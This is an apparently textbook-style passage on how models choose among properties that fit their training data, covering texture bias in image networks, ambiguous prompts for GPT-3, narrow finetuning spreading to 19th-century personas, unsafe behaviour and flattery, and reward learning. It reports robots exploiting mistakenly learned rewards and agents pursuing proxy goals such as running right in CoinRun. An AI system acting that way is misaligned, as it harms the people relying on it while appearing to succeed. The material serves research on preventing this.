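The last example assumed a prior of 60 percent for "breaking glass". A trained model contains no such list of prior probabilities, so researchers have to infer its inductive bias from its behaviour. They choose two properties and show the model only cases that have both or neither, so that both properties fit every label. Then they test it on cases that have one property without the other and count how often its answers follow each. For the household robot, the labels might cover eight blue glass objects that the supervisor penalizes and eight objects that are neither blue nor glass, which she approves. The test would use clear drinking glasses and blue plastic cups.

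When the two properties imply opposite yes-or-no answers in every test case, a model that follows one property in 90 percent of cases follows the other in 10 percent. A figure near 50 percent can mean that the model mixes the two properties, guesses, or uses a third property that nobody measured.

### Texture and shape in image networks

In ordinary photographs, an animal's outline and its fur both show what it is. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated these cues with a program that repaints one photograph with the texture of another. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to four image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories,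 and the instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

| Viewer | Answers that followed the shape | Answers that followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because both people and networks found many of the repainted images hard to recognize.

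ImageNet's labels did little to rule out texture as the property to learn. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that processes images only in 9-by-9-pixel patches, too small to show an object's outline. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary test photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for a standard ResNet-50.

They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which produced many training examples where shape still predicted the label but texture did not. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed shape 81 percent of the time when the two cues conflicted, up from 22 percent. The same network design can therefore learn either property, depending on the training images. The new network also placed the correct label in its top five for 82.6 percent of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on ordinary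 photographs did so for only 16.4 percent of the repainted ones.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) criticizes the test images because the texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered many more pixels than the shape did. When the researchers masked the background in white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily. People chose shape in the original images, so this imbalance can't fully explain why people and networks differ. But the 22 percent figure depends partly on how Geirhos and colleagues made the images.

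### Properties that are easy to extract

The effect of pixel counts is an example of a more general one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a property's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data in which they could change each one separately. Every example had two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, which they combined into an input x of 100 numbers:

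x = α₁·w₁·z₁ + α₂·w₂·z₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are fixed random directions, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly each hidden number contributes to the input. The label is +1 or −1. A hidden number's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, and raising its α makes it more available.

The two numbers were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would use both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network's reliance on the more available number with that classifier's. When both numbers matched the label 90 percent of the time, the networks relied too much on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied mainly on the more available number even when it was less predictive.

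This bias grew as the researchers added layers to the network. Networks with only linear units had little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified model of very wide two-layer networks. They found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on pictures that each contained a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied on the larger shape even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better.

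Suppose the robot has broken only one kind of object, a small glass ornament that always stands on a large blue cloth. A network that learns from camera images could easily link the penalty to the cloth, which fills more of the picture. This would fit every label, but the robot would then avoid blue cloths and knock over ornaments that stand on bare wood.

Predictivity and availability may be harder to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a misleading property became more available to the network when it agreed with the true label more often. If several misleading properties affect the labels, the paper's measure of availability cannot detect one that the network learns later than the others.

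### Language models with 16 examples

A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, without retraining. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples each in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one case, eight positive film reviews were labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the label could stand for the opinion or the subject. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 cases where opinion and subject implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

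The January 2023 tests used two versions of GPT-3, the original and one that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both are several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest, but the test design works with any model.

With reviews, both versions generally followed the opinion and ignored alternatives such as the review's length or whether it ended with an exclamation mark. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow clues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning. For comments that were either toxic or harmless, neither version clearly favored one property over another.

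Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual property, for example towards the exclamation mark and away from the opinion. They changed the prompt in one of four ways:

- They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the property, such as "short" and "long".
- They added an instruction to use the property.
- They added a fixed explanation after each example, such as a remark that the review ends with an exclamation mark.
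- They replaced half of the examples with distinguishing examples that only the intended property fitted.

The table shows how often each model followed the intended property, averaged over all the datasets.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
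| Distinguishing examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Explanations worked much better than distinguishing examples for the instruction-trained model, even though all 16 explained examples still fitted both properties. For the original model, distinguishing examples worked best and instructions did not help.

One distinguishing example leaves only one of the two candidate properties consistent with the labels. But the instruction-trained model received eight and still followed the wrong property almost half the time. Si and colleagues suggest that a model may learn from a prompt partly by recognizing a task it already knows, rather than by working out a rule from the examples.

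How well a change worked also depended on the property. The instruction-trained model initially followed the source of a text (government documents or fiction) in 28.7 percent of cases. Label words raised this to 95.5 percent, while distinguishing examples raised it only to 66 percent. When the property was the number of words two sentences shared, label words made the model slightly worse. Distinguishing examples helped most for this property, but raised the figure only from 39.2 to 51.9 percent.

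### People and models on the same ambiguous tasks

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared models with people on a test called AmbiBench. Each sentence has two properties that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The researchers chose three pairs of properties, and in each prompt they picked one property of a pair at random as the correct one.

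Tamkin and colleagues showed people and models two labelled sentences, which left the correct property open, and an instruction that either named the property or didn't. When the instruction named it, people answered perfectly on all but one of the six tasks, and the best models came close. When it didn't, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent, as expected. On the negation task, however, people labelled sentences perfectly by whether they contained "not", without being told that this mattered. The researchers suggest that people find negation especially noticeable and the models do not.

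In the other experiment, participants got no instruction and had to work out the property from up to 20 sentences, learning the right answer after each guess. If the two properties vary independently, each sentence after the first has an even chance of telling them apart, so after five sentences only one prompt in 16 is still ambiguous. The best model, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, did significantly better than the people, but every model fell well short of a learner that used the evidence perfectly. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, because the participants may have been tired or distracted.

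Si and colleagues found that an instruction-trained model made poor use of eight distinguishing examples, but their experiment measured something different. They often paired a familiar task with a superficial clue, and the model's existing preference was strong enough to outweigh the labels. In AmbiBench, both properties are ordinary facts about what a sentence means, so a model has little reason to favour either and the examples can determine which one it picks.

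A model can also learn to handle ambiguity better. Tamkin and colleagues retrained the original GPT-3 on only 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It then did as well as the instruction-trained model, and a little better on the first eight sentences. Retraining on similar prompts in which only one property varied brought no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from learning that examples can have two readings and that later examples show which one is right.

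### Old bird names

A broader rule can also fit the training data without anyone noticing. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named a bird species using a 19th-century name that is no longer in use. Afterwards, the model responded in other conversations as if it were the 19th century. For example, it gave 38 as the number of US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on a range of open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

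At least two rules fit the 208 examples. The model could act as if it were the 19th century everywhere, or only when someone asks about birds. Both rules make the training data D equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

P(everywhere | D) / P(only birds | D) = P(everywhere) / P(only birds).

The examples favour both rules over the model's usual modern behaviour, since a modern assistant would hardly ever name only obsolete species. But they don't favour either rule over the other, so any preference between them must come from the prior, as with the penalties under weak sampling.

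Betley and colleagues think the prior came from pretraining. GPT-4.1 had seen many texts by people from the 19th century and probably none by someone who is from the 19th century only when naming birds. They also point to related work on models retrained to give harmful medical advice, in which a model that gave bad advice only about medicine needed larger changes to its weights than one that behaved badly in general, so the narrow rule was the more complex one for the model. They add that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it.

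The training method could have caused the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that LoRA, which restricts how much retraining can change a model, kept their model close to what it already knew. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tests the restriction on two other traits, unsafe behaviour and flattery, in five models. LoRA and another standard restriction did little to change how far the traits spread beyond the training topic. How strongly the model showed the trait on the training topic mattered more. A line fitted to some models also predicted the spread in a model left out of the fit, fairly well for unsafe behaviour (a median R² of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect prediction) and very well for flattery (0.94).

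A robot retrained on penalties for broken vases could generalize too broadly in the same way. It might become overly cautious around everything in the house, including the dishes it has to wash. Tests with vases would not reveal this, because the robot would avoid vases whether it had learned to avoid only them or everything in the house.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

The models in the experiments so far gave answers, but a robot also acts on what it has learned, which makes a wrong choice of property more serious. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict which of two simulated runs a supervisor would prefer. The supervisor was a program that applied a known true reward. They then trained a robot to maximize the reward the network had learned and measured how well it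 did the intended task.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the true reward | Success with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but the robots trained on them performed badly. The rewards scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so poor training of the robots was not the cause.

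In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face, where "bring the spoon closer to the mouth" and "move the spoon further back" describe the same movement. The network learned something like the second, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the arm task, runs with fast joints happened to be slightly better than average in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

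These failures show why good test accuracy can be misleading. The 1,770 test comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data, so they contained few cases where the right rule and the wrong one disagree. Training on the learned reward then moves the robot away from those runs and towards behaviour that the reward overrates, which is where the two rules disagree. A robot trained with a mistaken penalty would similarly learn shortcuts that the penalty wrongly allows, including ones that cause damage nobody had labelled.

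Tien and colleagues used 52,326 comparisons for these results. That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, so the behaviour in the data was probably much less varied than the number of comparisons suggests.

They then varied the conditions to find out what made the problem worse.

**Distractor features.** The reward in the arm task depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received the joints' angles and speeds. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these irrelevant features, and removing them all improved it drastically. Removing irrelevant features didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which is relevant.

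Some of the simulated supervisors made mistakes, chose the better run only noisily, or skipped pairs in which both runs were bad. The learned rewards still predicted comparisons accurately, but the robots did much worse. This does not necessarily contradict the theorems described earlier, in which a supervisor's noise makes it possible to infer how much worse one outcome is than another, because those theorems assume unlimited data and here the simulated supervisor judged each pair only once.

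When the network could not observe the food on the spoon, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 97.3 percent when the network saw every relevant feature. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the low success rate came from the network's failure to learn what the supervisor wanted.

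The itch-scratching task remained difficult even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and a perfect supervisor. Adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch sharply improved performance. As with the rug in the box-pushing task, having the right feature mattered more than having additional labels.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study the same problem when the learner has a fixed collection of runs. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with still water, so "reach the goal" and "keep the water still" fit the same runs. In the other three, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90 percent of the training worlds,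 but it can have any position or colour in the test worlds.

Training on ordinary comparisons often rewarded the wrong property. The outcome varied between repetitions of the same experiment, so the choice of property depended partly on chance. In the world with lava, five repetitions gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8.

Chen and colleagues proposed a method that picks the most informative run next and asks the supervisor where it belongs in a ranking of all the runs so far. A complete ranking of n distinct runs yields n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, most of which the supervisor doesn't have to make directly. The method raised the average return in the lava world to 17.65 and cut the standard deviation to about 2. Its average was also higher in four of the other worlds, but the evidence is modest because there were only five repetitions. In the remaining world, where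 the agent has to find the right door, every method did badly.

### Goals that coincide during training

An agent can choose the wrong property even if every reward it receives is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin, which in the usual version is always at the right-hand end of the level. Chen and colleagues explain that agents trained on this version can learn to run to the right instead of towards the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues another goal that fitted its training equally well. In earlier experiments, placing the coin elsewhere in 2 percent of the training levels was enough to prevent it.

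Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare distinguishing levels can be before training fails. They consider a true goal, such as "reach the coin", and a *proxy* goal, such as "run to the right". In some levels, the best behaviour for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, the best behaviour for the proxy can score more than C below the maximum on the true goal, where scores run from 0 to 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels after deployment.

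Training never finds the very best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, it may accept one that pursues only the proxy. Such a policy can score perfectly on the levels that don't distinguish the goals and lose at most 1 point on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. After deployment, its average loss can exceed β·C. With ε = 0.02, α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the loss would be at most 0.01 in training and could exceed 0.45 afterwards.

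They propose training against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary tries to maximize the agent's *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Here π is the agent's policy, θ a level and V the expected score. If the agent always runs to the right, its regret is highest where the coin is on the left, so the adversary shows it those levels until it learns not to. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of this, the agent's regret is at most ε on any mix of the levels the adversary can choose.

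In two sets of mazes used in the experiments, a mouse looked for cheese, which was usually in the top left corner in one set and on a dish in the other. In a third set, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the training levels had many chests and few keys, so hoarding keys worked well. After ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse pursued the wrong goal unless about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing, or 1 percent in the dish mazes. With an adversary, 1 percent was enough in the corner mazes. With the strongest adversary, every share above zero that the researchers tried was enough, down to one level in 100,000.

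The researchers had computed the exact best score for each level and given it to that adversary. Without these scores, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests. It had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, and the agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests.

This method can prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal only if the true reward is available in the distinguishing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. The vase robot has no such reward. Suppose it has learned a penalty for touching blue objects. An adversary that measures regret by this penalty would find nothing wrong with a robot that smashes clear drinking glasses, so it would have no reason to show it more of them. (Minimax regret can also serve as a rule for choosing actions while several penalties are still possible, which a later section discusses.)

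### Simplicity, ease of extraction and pretraining

One explanation for these choices is that models learn the simplest property that fits, but whether this holds depends on what counts as simple. A program that checks whether a review ends with an exclamation mark is much shorter than one that judges whether the review is favourable, yet both versions of GPT-3 generally followed the opinion. Betley and colleagues instead define simplicity by how little a model's weights have to change, which depends on what the model has already learned.

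Ease of extraction has better experimental support. Hermann and colleagues varied it while holding predictivity fixed, and the networks' choices changed accordingly. They also cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive properties typically used the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. However, the evidence comes mostly from small networks and image classifiers, and Si and colleagues point out that ease of extraction is not straightforward to measure for a language model that learns from a prompt.

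Pretraining may matter because it determines which properties are easy to extract. A network trained from scratch can extract the last character of a review more easily than the opinion, but a model pretrained on millions of reviews may extract both equally easily. This would reconcile the image results with the text results, and it fits the earlier finding that pretraining helped models detect when bird type and background disagreed. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A direct test would vary the pretraining data and check whether a model's choice between two properties changed as predicted.

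Larger models do not always pick the intended property. Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks, and Tien and colleagues found that a larger reward network did not necessarily lead to a better robot. When models on AmbiBench had to learn from examples alone, a smaller version of the original GPT-3 reliably did better than the largest one and about as well as people. Training on human feedback made the smaller model worse and the largest one much better. Only the largest models with this training did better than people.

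The intended property in these tests is also usually the conventional one. The instruction-trained GPT-3 was better at choosing it, but when Si and colleagues wanted the other property, that model started at 30.5 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for the original model. The additional training would probably help a supervisor who objects to broken glass, but one who objects to the robot touching anything blue might need to provide more labels.

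Even experts find it hard to tell from training data what a model will learn. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict unintended changes in behaviour from 64 sets of training data. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. A leading language model was right in 86 percent.

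## Evidence other than labelled outcomes

If experts predict only a little better than chance what a model will learn from its training data, a designer has good reason to collect evidence that distinguishes the candidate properties before training. Besides labelling outcomes, a supervisor reveals what she minds by how she moves around her house, what condition she keeps it in, and how she steps in when the robot does something wrong. This evidence can be easier to collect, since nobody has to break a drinking glass to find out that she walks around it. But the robot has to assume something about how her preferences produce what it observes.

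### One person in several environments

In the kitchen described earlier, a person who always walks four extra steps around the vase shows only that breaking it is worse for her than four steps. Moving the furniture to lengthen the detour reveals more. If she still goes around when the detour takes 8 extra steps but walks through the vase when it takes 16, the penalty is between 8 and 16 steps, and testing a detour of 12 would halve that range.

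Amin and Singh turned this idea into an algorithm. The experimenter has a list of d outcomes, say eight, including an undamaged house, a broken glass vase and a broken clay vase. The experimenter may choose any rules for how one outcome leads to another, and observes what the person would do in each.

1. The experimenter arranges the outcomes in pairs and lets the person either stay in an outcome for good or switch to its partner. Her choices eliminate half the candidates for the best outcome, so three experiments find it. Three more find the worst.
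2. In each remaining outcome, the person can stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst outcome with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Suppose she prefers the gamble to a broken clay vase when α is below 0.3 and refuses it when α is higher. On a scale where the worst outcome scores 0 and the best 1, the broken clay vase scores 0.7.
3. The experimenter finds this switching point by repeatedly halving the range of α, for all the outcomes at once. Seven experiments narrow each range to less than 0.01.

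This requires 13 experiments for eight outcomes and 27 for 1,024. In general, the number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error. After these experiments, only the representational unidentifiability described earlier remains.

However, no experimenter can make a broken clay vase turn into an undamaged house with probability 0.7. Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic and offer a second method for an experimenter with a limited list of environments. At each step, the method calculates the smallest volume of possible rewards that each environment could rule out, and picks the environment for which this volume is largest. If the best plan with n environments rules out a certain volume, this method comes within ε of that volume after at most n·ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the volume of all the rewards considered.

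One study tested the idea on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With observations from a single maze, even the best of 100 random mazes left an average error above 5 points on the worst-estimated square. Changing the walls can reveal values that can't be inferred from one maze. For example, an agent that always walks to square x may also value square y a little, and it will choose y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

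For the vase robot, the most useful new environments contain different objects. If the person steps around a clear drinking glass but knocks over a clay pot to save four steps, her behaviour distinguishes "breaking glass" from "breaking vases" as well as two labels would. But her behaviour shows only what she minds doing herself. She handles her blue cups every day, so a robot that learned from her behaviour would rule out "touching blue objects" as the penalized property, even if she objects to the robot touching them.

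### Two people with the same preferences

Sometimes the learner can't arrange experiments but can observe two people who want the same things in different circumstances. Haoyang Cao and colleagues studied this case in 2021 for people who choose better actions more often, as in the Boltzmann model. One such person's behaviour doesn't determine the potential described earlier, which is one number for every state. A second person's behaviour leaves another set of numbers undetermined, but both sets have to produce the same reward.

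Let v₁ and v₂ be two functions that assign a number to each state, γ₁ and γ₂ the two people's discounts, and E₁ and E₂ averages over the next state s′ in their two environments. Cao and colleagues require that

v₁(s) − γ₁·E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂·E₂[v₂(s′)] for every state s and action a

holds only if v₁ or v₂ is constant. In that case the two people's behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant.

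This condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, the number of its independent rows. The test is simplest when both people live in the same environment and differ only in patience. For each action a, let T_a be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The learner picks one action, subtracts every other action's table from that action's table, and stacks the results. The reward is identifiable exactly when the stack has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

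A house with one vase passes this test. It has two states, intact and broken, and two actions, careful and careless. The careless action breaks an intact vase, and a broken vase stays broken under either action. The actions therefore differ only when the vase is intact, so the difference between their tables has a single non-zero row, (1, −1). Its rank is 1, which equals |S| − 1.

Comparing a patient person with an impatient one helps distinguish the one-off rule from the standing rule in the earlier example. With a discount factor of 0.9, the patient person loses 9 points for a broken vase under either rule. With a discount factor of 0.5, the impatient person loses 9 points under the one-off rule but only 1 under the standing rule. If saving the vase means losing 4 points immediately, the patient person usually saves it under either rule, but the impatient person usually does so only under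 the one-off rule.

A learner can't identify some preferences from behaviour, no matter how many people it observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous variable*, a part of the state that changes regardless of what anyone does. Suppose a second vase stands in a locked cabinet, where only an earthquake could break it. The people in the house might value the vase at 1 point or at 1,000, but they can't affect whether it breaks, so they behave the same way in both cases. This ambiguity becomes harmful when a robot that can unlock the cabinet arrives, because the robot could break the vase.

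The test also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly, and small errors in them can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated probabilities. They show that identification is easier when the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of a few features. They also show that a reward learned from two people can sometimes guarantee the best behaviour in a particular third environment, even if it isn't fully identified. The assumption that both people want exactly the same things is probably the hardest to meet in a household.

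### Rules inferred from what nobody does

People also follow rules, called *constraints*, that no task reward can outweigh. The strictest constraints ban something outright, while looser ones limit how often it may happen on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that infer constraints from demonstrations. They note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Most methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the learner already knows the reward.

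In the kitchen, the assumed reward subtracts a point for each step, so the learner plans the direct route through the vase. Because the person never goes that way, the learner infers that something on the direct route is forbidden, plans again without it, and repeats the comparison until its route matches hers. If she took the detour because it passes the coffee machine, the assumed reward would be wrong and the learner would infer a ban that doesn't exist.

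Bans on breaking glass, breaking vases, breaking anything, or crossing the middle of the kitchen would all explain her route equally well. The usual choice, which Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed in 2020, is the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations well. If there are only two routes and she is noisily rational with b = 1, she would take the detour 1.8 percent of the time without a constraint. A ban on breaking glass vases raises this to 100 percent. If the kitchen contains nothing made of clay, an additional ban on breaking clay vases can't raise it further, so the learner leaves it out.

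A learner can instead treat whatever nobody has demonstrated as unsafe. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) motivates its robot tests with the reasoning that if no expert ever visits some places, it is reasonable to infer that they are unsafe. Lindner and colleagues (2024) developed a systematic version. Their learner describes each demonstrated behaviour by its average features, such as the number of clay vases broken per trip. It accepts a new behaviour only if its features lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrated ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

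The learner uses averages because the constraints limit average costs. If two ways of behaving both stay within such a limit, any mixture of them does too. The learner therefore never accepts a forbidden behaviour if the demonstrators obeyed the constraints and the features capture what the constraints are about. It also doesn't need to know what each demonstrator was trying to achieve.

Suppose the demonstrations come from a house where a glass vase stands on the direct route and a clay vase stands in a corner nobody has reason to visit.

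| Behaviour | What the demonstrations contain | Smallest set of constraints | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the glass vase | everyone walks around it | forbidden | forbidden |
| Breaking the clay vase | nobody goes near it | allowed | forbidden |
| Crossing the garden | nobody goes there | allowed | forbidden, if garden crossings are a feature |

Given the same demonstrations, the smallest set allows the robot to break the clay vase, while the convex hull forbids it. The smallest set allows any damage that nobody has had occasion to avoid, and it adds a ban on breaking the vase only when someone goes out of her way to avoid it. The convex hull also forbids harmless shortcuts that nobody has had occasion to take, and it relaxes its ban on breaking clay when someone breaks some. If one person knocks over a clay pot on a tenth of her trips, the hull allows the robot to do so on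 up to a tenth of its own.

Liu, Luo and colleagues also propose a method that learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is in each state, instead of choosing one of the two answers. In principle, this would let a robot distinguish glass vases, which people clearly avoid, from clay vases, about which it has no evidence.

Known constraints can also hide a person's preferences. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions, which we can treat as a shortcut and a detour. Suppose the shortcut is worth 2 points more to a person, so with b = 1 she would take it on 88 percent of trips. A household rule caps this at 75 percent, so she takes it on exactly 75 percent. A learner that isn't given the rule infers that the shortcut is worth ln 3, or about 1.1 points, more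 than the detour. A learner that is given the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1 points, so values of 2 and 200 fit equally well.

They prove that this happens whenever a constraint is *active*, meaning that the person has reached its limit. The rewards that fit then include everything that potential shaping allows, plus any positive multiple of the constraint's cost. For example, if a child's parents forbid her to run in the hall, her walking doesn't show whether she cares about the vase there.

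The ambiguity matters once the rule changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward guarantees the right behaviour under all small changes to the environment and all changes to the limits only if the learner knows the reward up to a constant. Without restrictions on the possible rewards, demonstrations never determine the reward this closely in a world with more than one state. They can do so if the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features, as long as no combination of the features can imitate shaping or the constraint's cost.

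They also calculate how many demonstrations are enough to match a person's performance, which is easier than finding her reward. With four features between −1 and 1, a permitted loss of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their formula gives about 16,000 demonstrations. A learner may need far fewer, but this guarantee doesn't help a supervisor who wants to give only three.

### An intact vase as evidence

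A robot can learn something before anyone demonstrates anything. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues pointed out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state in which a robot finds a house contains information about what they want. Their algorithm considers the histories that could have led to the present state s₀ and asks how probable that state would be under each possible reward R:

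P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(history | R), over all histories that end in s₀.

Suppose a person has crossed the kitchen ten times before the robot arrives, and the vase on the direct route is still intact. With b = 1 and a detour of four extra steps, the probability that the vase survives depends on the penalty she attaches to breaking it.

| Penalty for breaking the vase | Chance that she takes the detour on one trip | Chance that the vase is intact after ten trips |
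|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | practically zero |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 8 | 98% | 83% |
| 500 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The intact vase rules out indifference and makes a small penalty unlikely, but it barely distinguishes a penalty of 8 from one of 500. It also doesn't show whether she minds breaking glass or only breaking vases, since the vase would be intact in both cases. A vase on a high shelf is even less informative, because it would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it.

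The robot has to know roughly how long people have lived in the house and how they could have moved around it. If the owner put the vase in the kitchen this morning, the robot learns nothing from ten years of people crossing the room. Some states are more informative than an intact object. A vase that someone has glued back together, for example, is evidence for the standing rule, because a person who cared only about the moment of breakage would have had no reason to mend it.

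### Correcting the movement or the scene

A supervisor can also push the robot's arm away from the vase. The push shows that she wanted a different movement, but it may also leave the arm higher, further from the edge of the table and on a longer path. In one common approach, the robot adjusts its weight on each feature in proportion to how much the push changed that feature, so it also learns preferences about height and path length that she doesn't have.

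Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot should update only the feature that a person's correction changed most, and found that this reduced unintended learning. The method assumes that a person corrects one thing at a time and that the features are on comparable scales. The method can pick out distance from the object and ignore height, but if the robot has separate features for distance to glass, to vases and to blue things, a push away from a blue glass vase changes all three equally.

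Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person correct the scene instead of the robot's movement. In a virtual version of the room, the robot replays the same movement while she rearranges the objects until it is acceptable. Because the movement stays the same, only the objects she moved can explain why it became acceptable.

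One experiment used a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup next to it that didn't matter. When the training examples showed the arm moving away from both objects, none of the models learned that the laptop was the reason. When the examples showed the laptop moving out from under the arm, one of the new models learned a cost function close to the correct one. This model received the arm's position relative to each object as an input. Two models that had to work out such relations themselves learned to avoid too wide an area.

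In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The supervisor's examples included some with a closed cup, marked to show she had no preference in those cases. An earlier method without access to the objects' attributes learned the same cost for both cups. The two models that learned relations on their own had almost no error with the closed cup.

The evidence is preliminary because the researchers generated all the examples themselves, entered the object types and attributes by hand, and have not yet tested how ordinary people would choose between moving the robot and editing the scene. Moving the vase shows only that this vase matters. To find out whether its material, shape or colour matters, the person has to swap it for another that differs in one attribute, such as a blue clay vase. These swaps require the same small variations as the labels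 in the earlier table, but all the breakages can be virtual.

### Asking which features matter

The supervisor could also name the features that matter to her. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person compares two examples, says which features determined her choice, and compares the examples on individual features. The method treats any feature she didn't mention as irrelevant and creates new training pairs by swapping the values of those features while keeping her answer.

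Suppose a person prefers a run in which the robot knocks over a wooden chair to one in which it breaks a blue glass vase, and says the reason was the broken glass. The learner can swap the two objects' colours, their shapes, or both to get three new comparisons without asking another question. The preference stays the same in each, so the learner can infer that colour and shape don't matter. With m unmentioned features, there can be up to 2^m − 1 swaps.

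In simulated tasks of choosing mushrooms and booking flights, this method learned accurate rewards with fewer comparisons than training on comparisons alone. In a study with human participants, the extra questions didn't significantly increase their effort.

When a person doesn't mention a feature, the method takes this as evidence that the feature is irrelevant, which may be wrong if she mentions only the most obvious reason. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only values that occur in the pair she has seen, so they don't assume that colour never matters.

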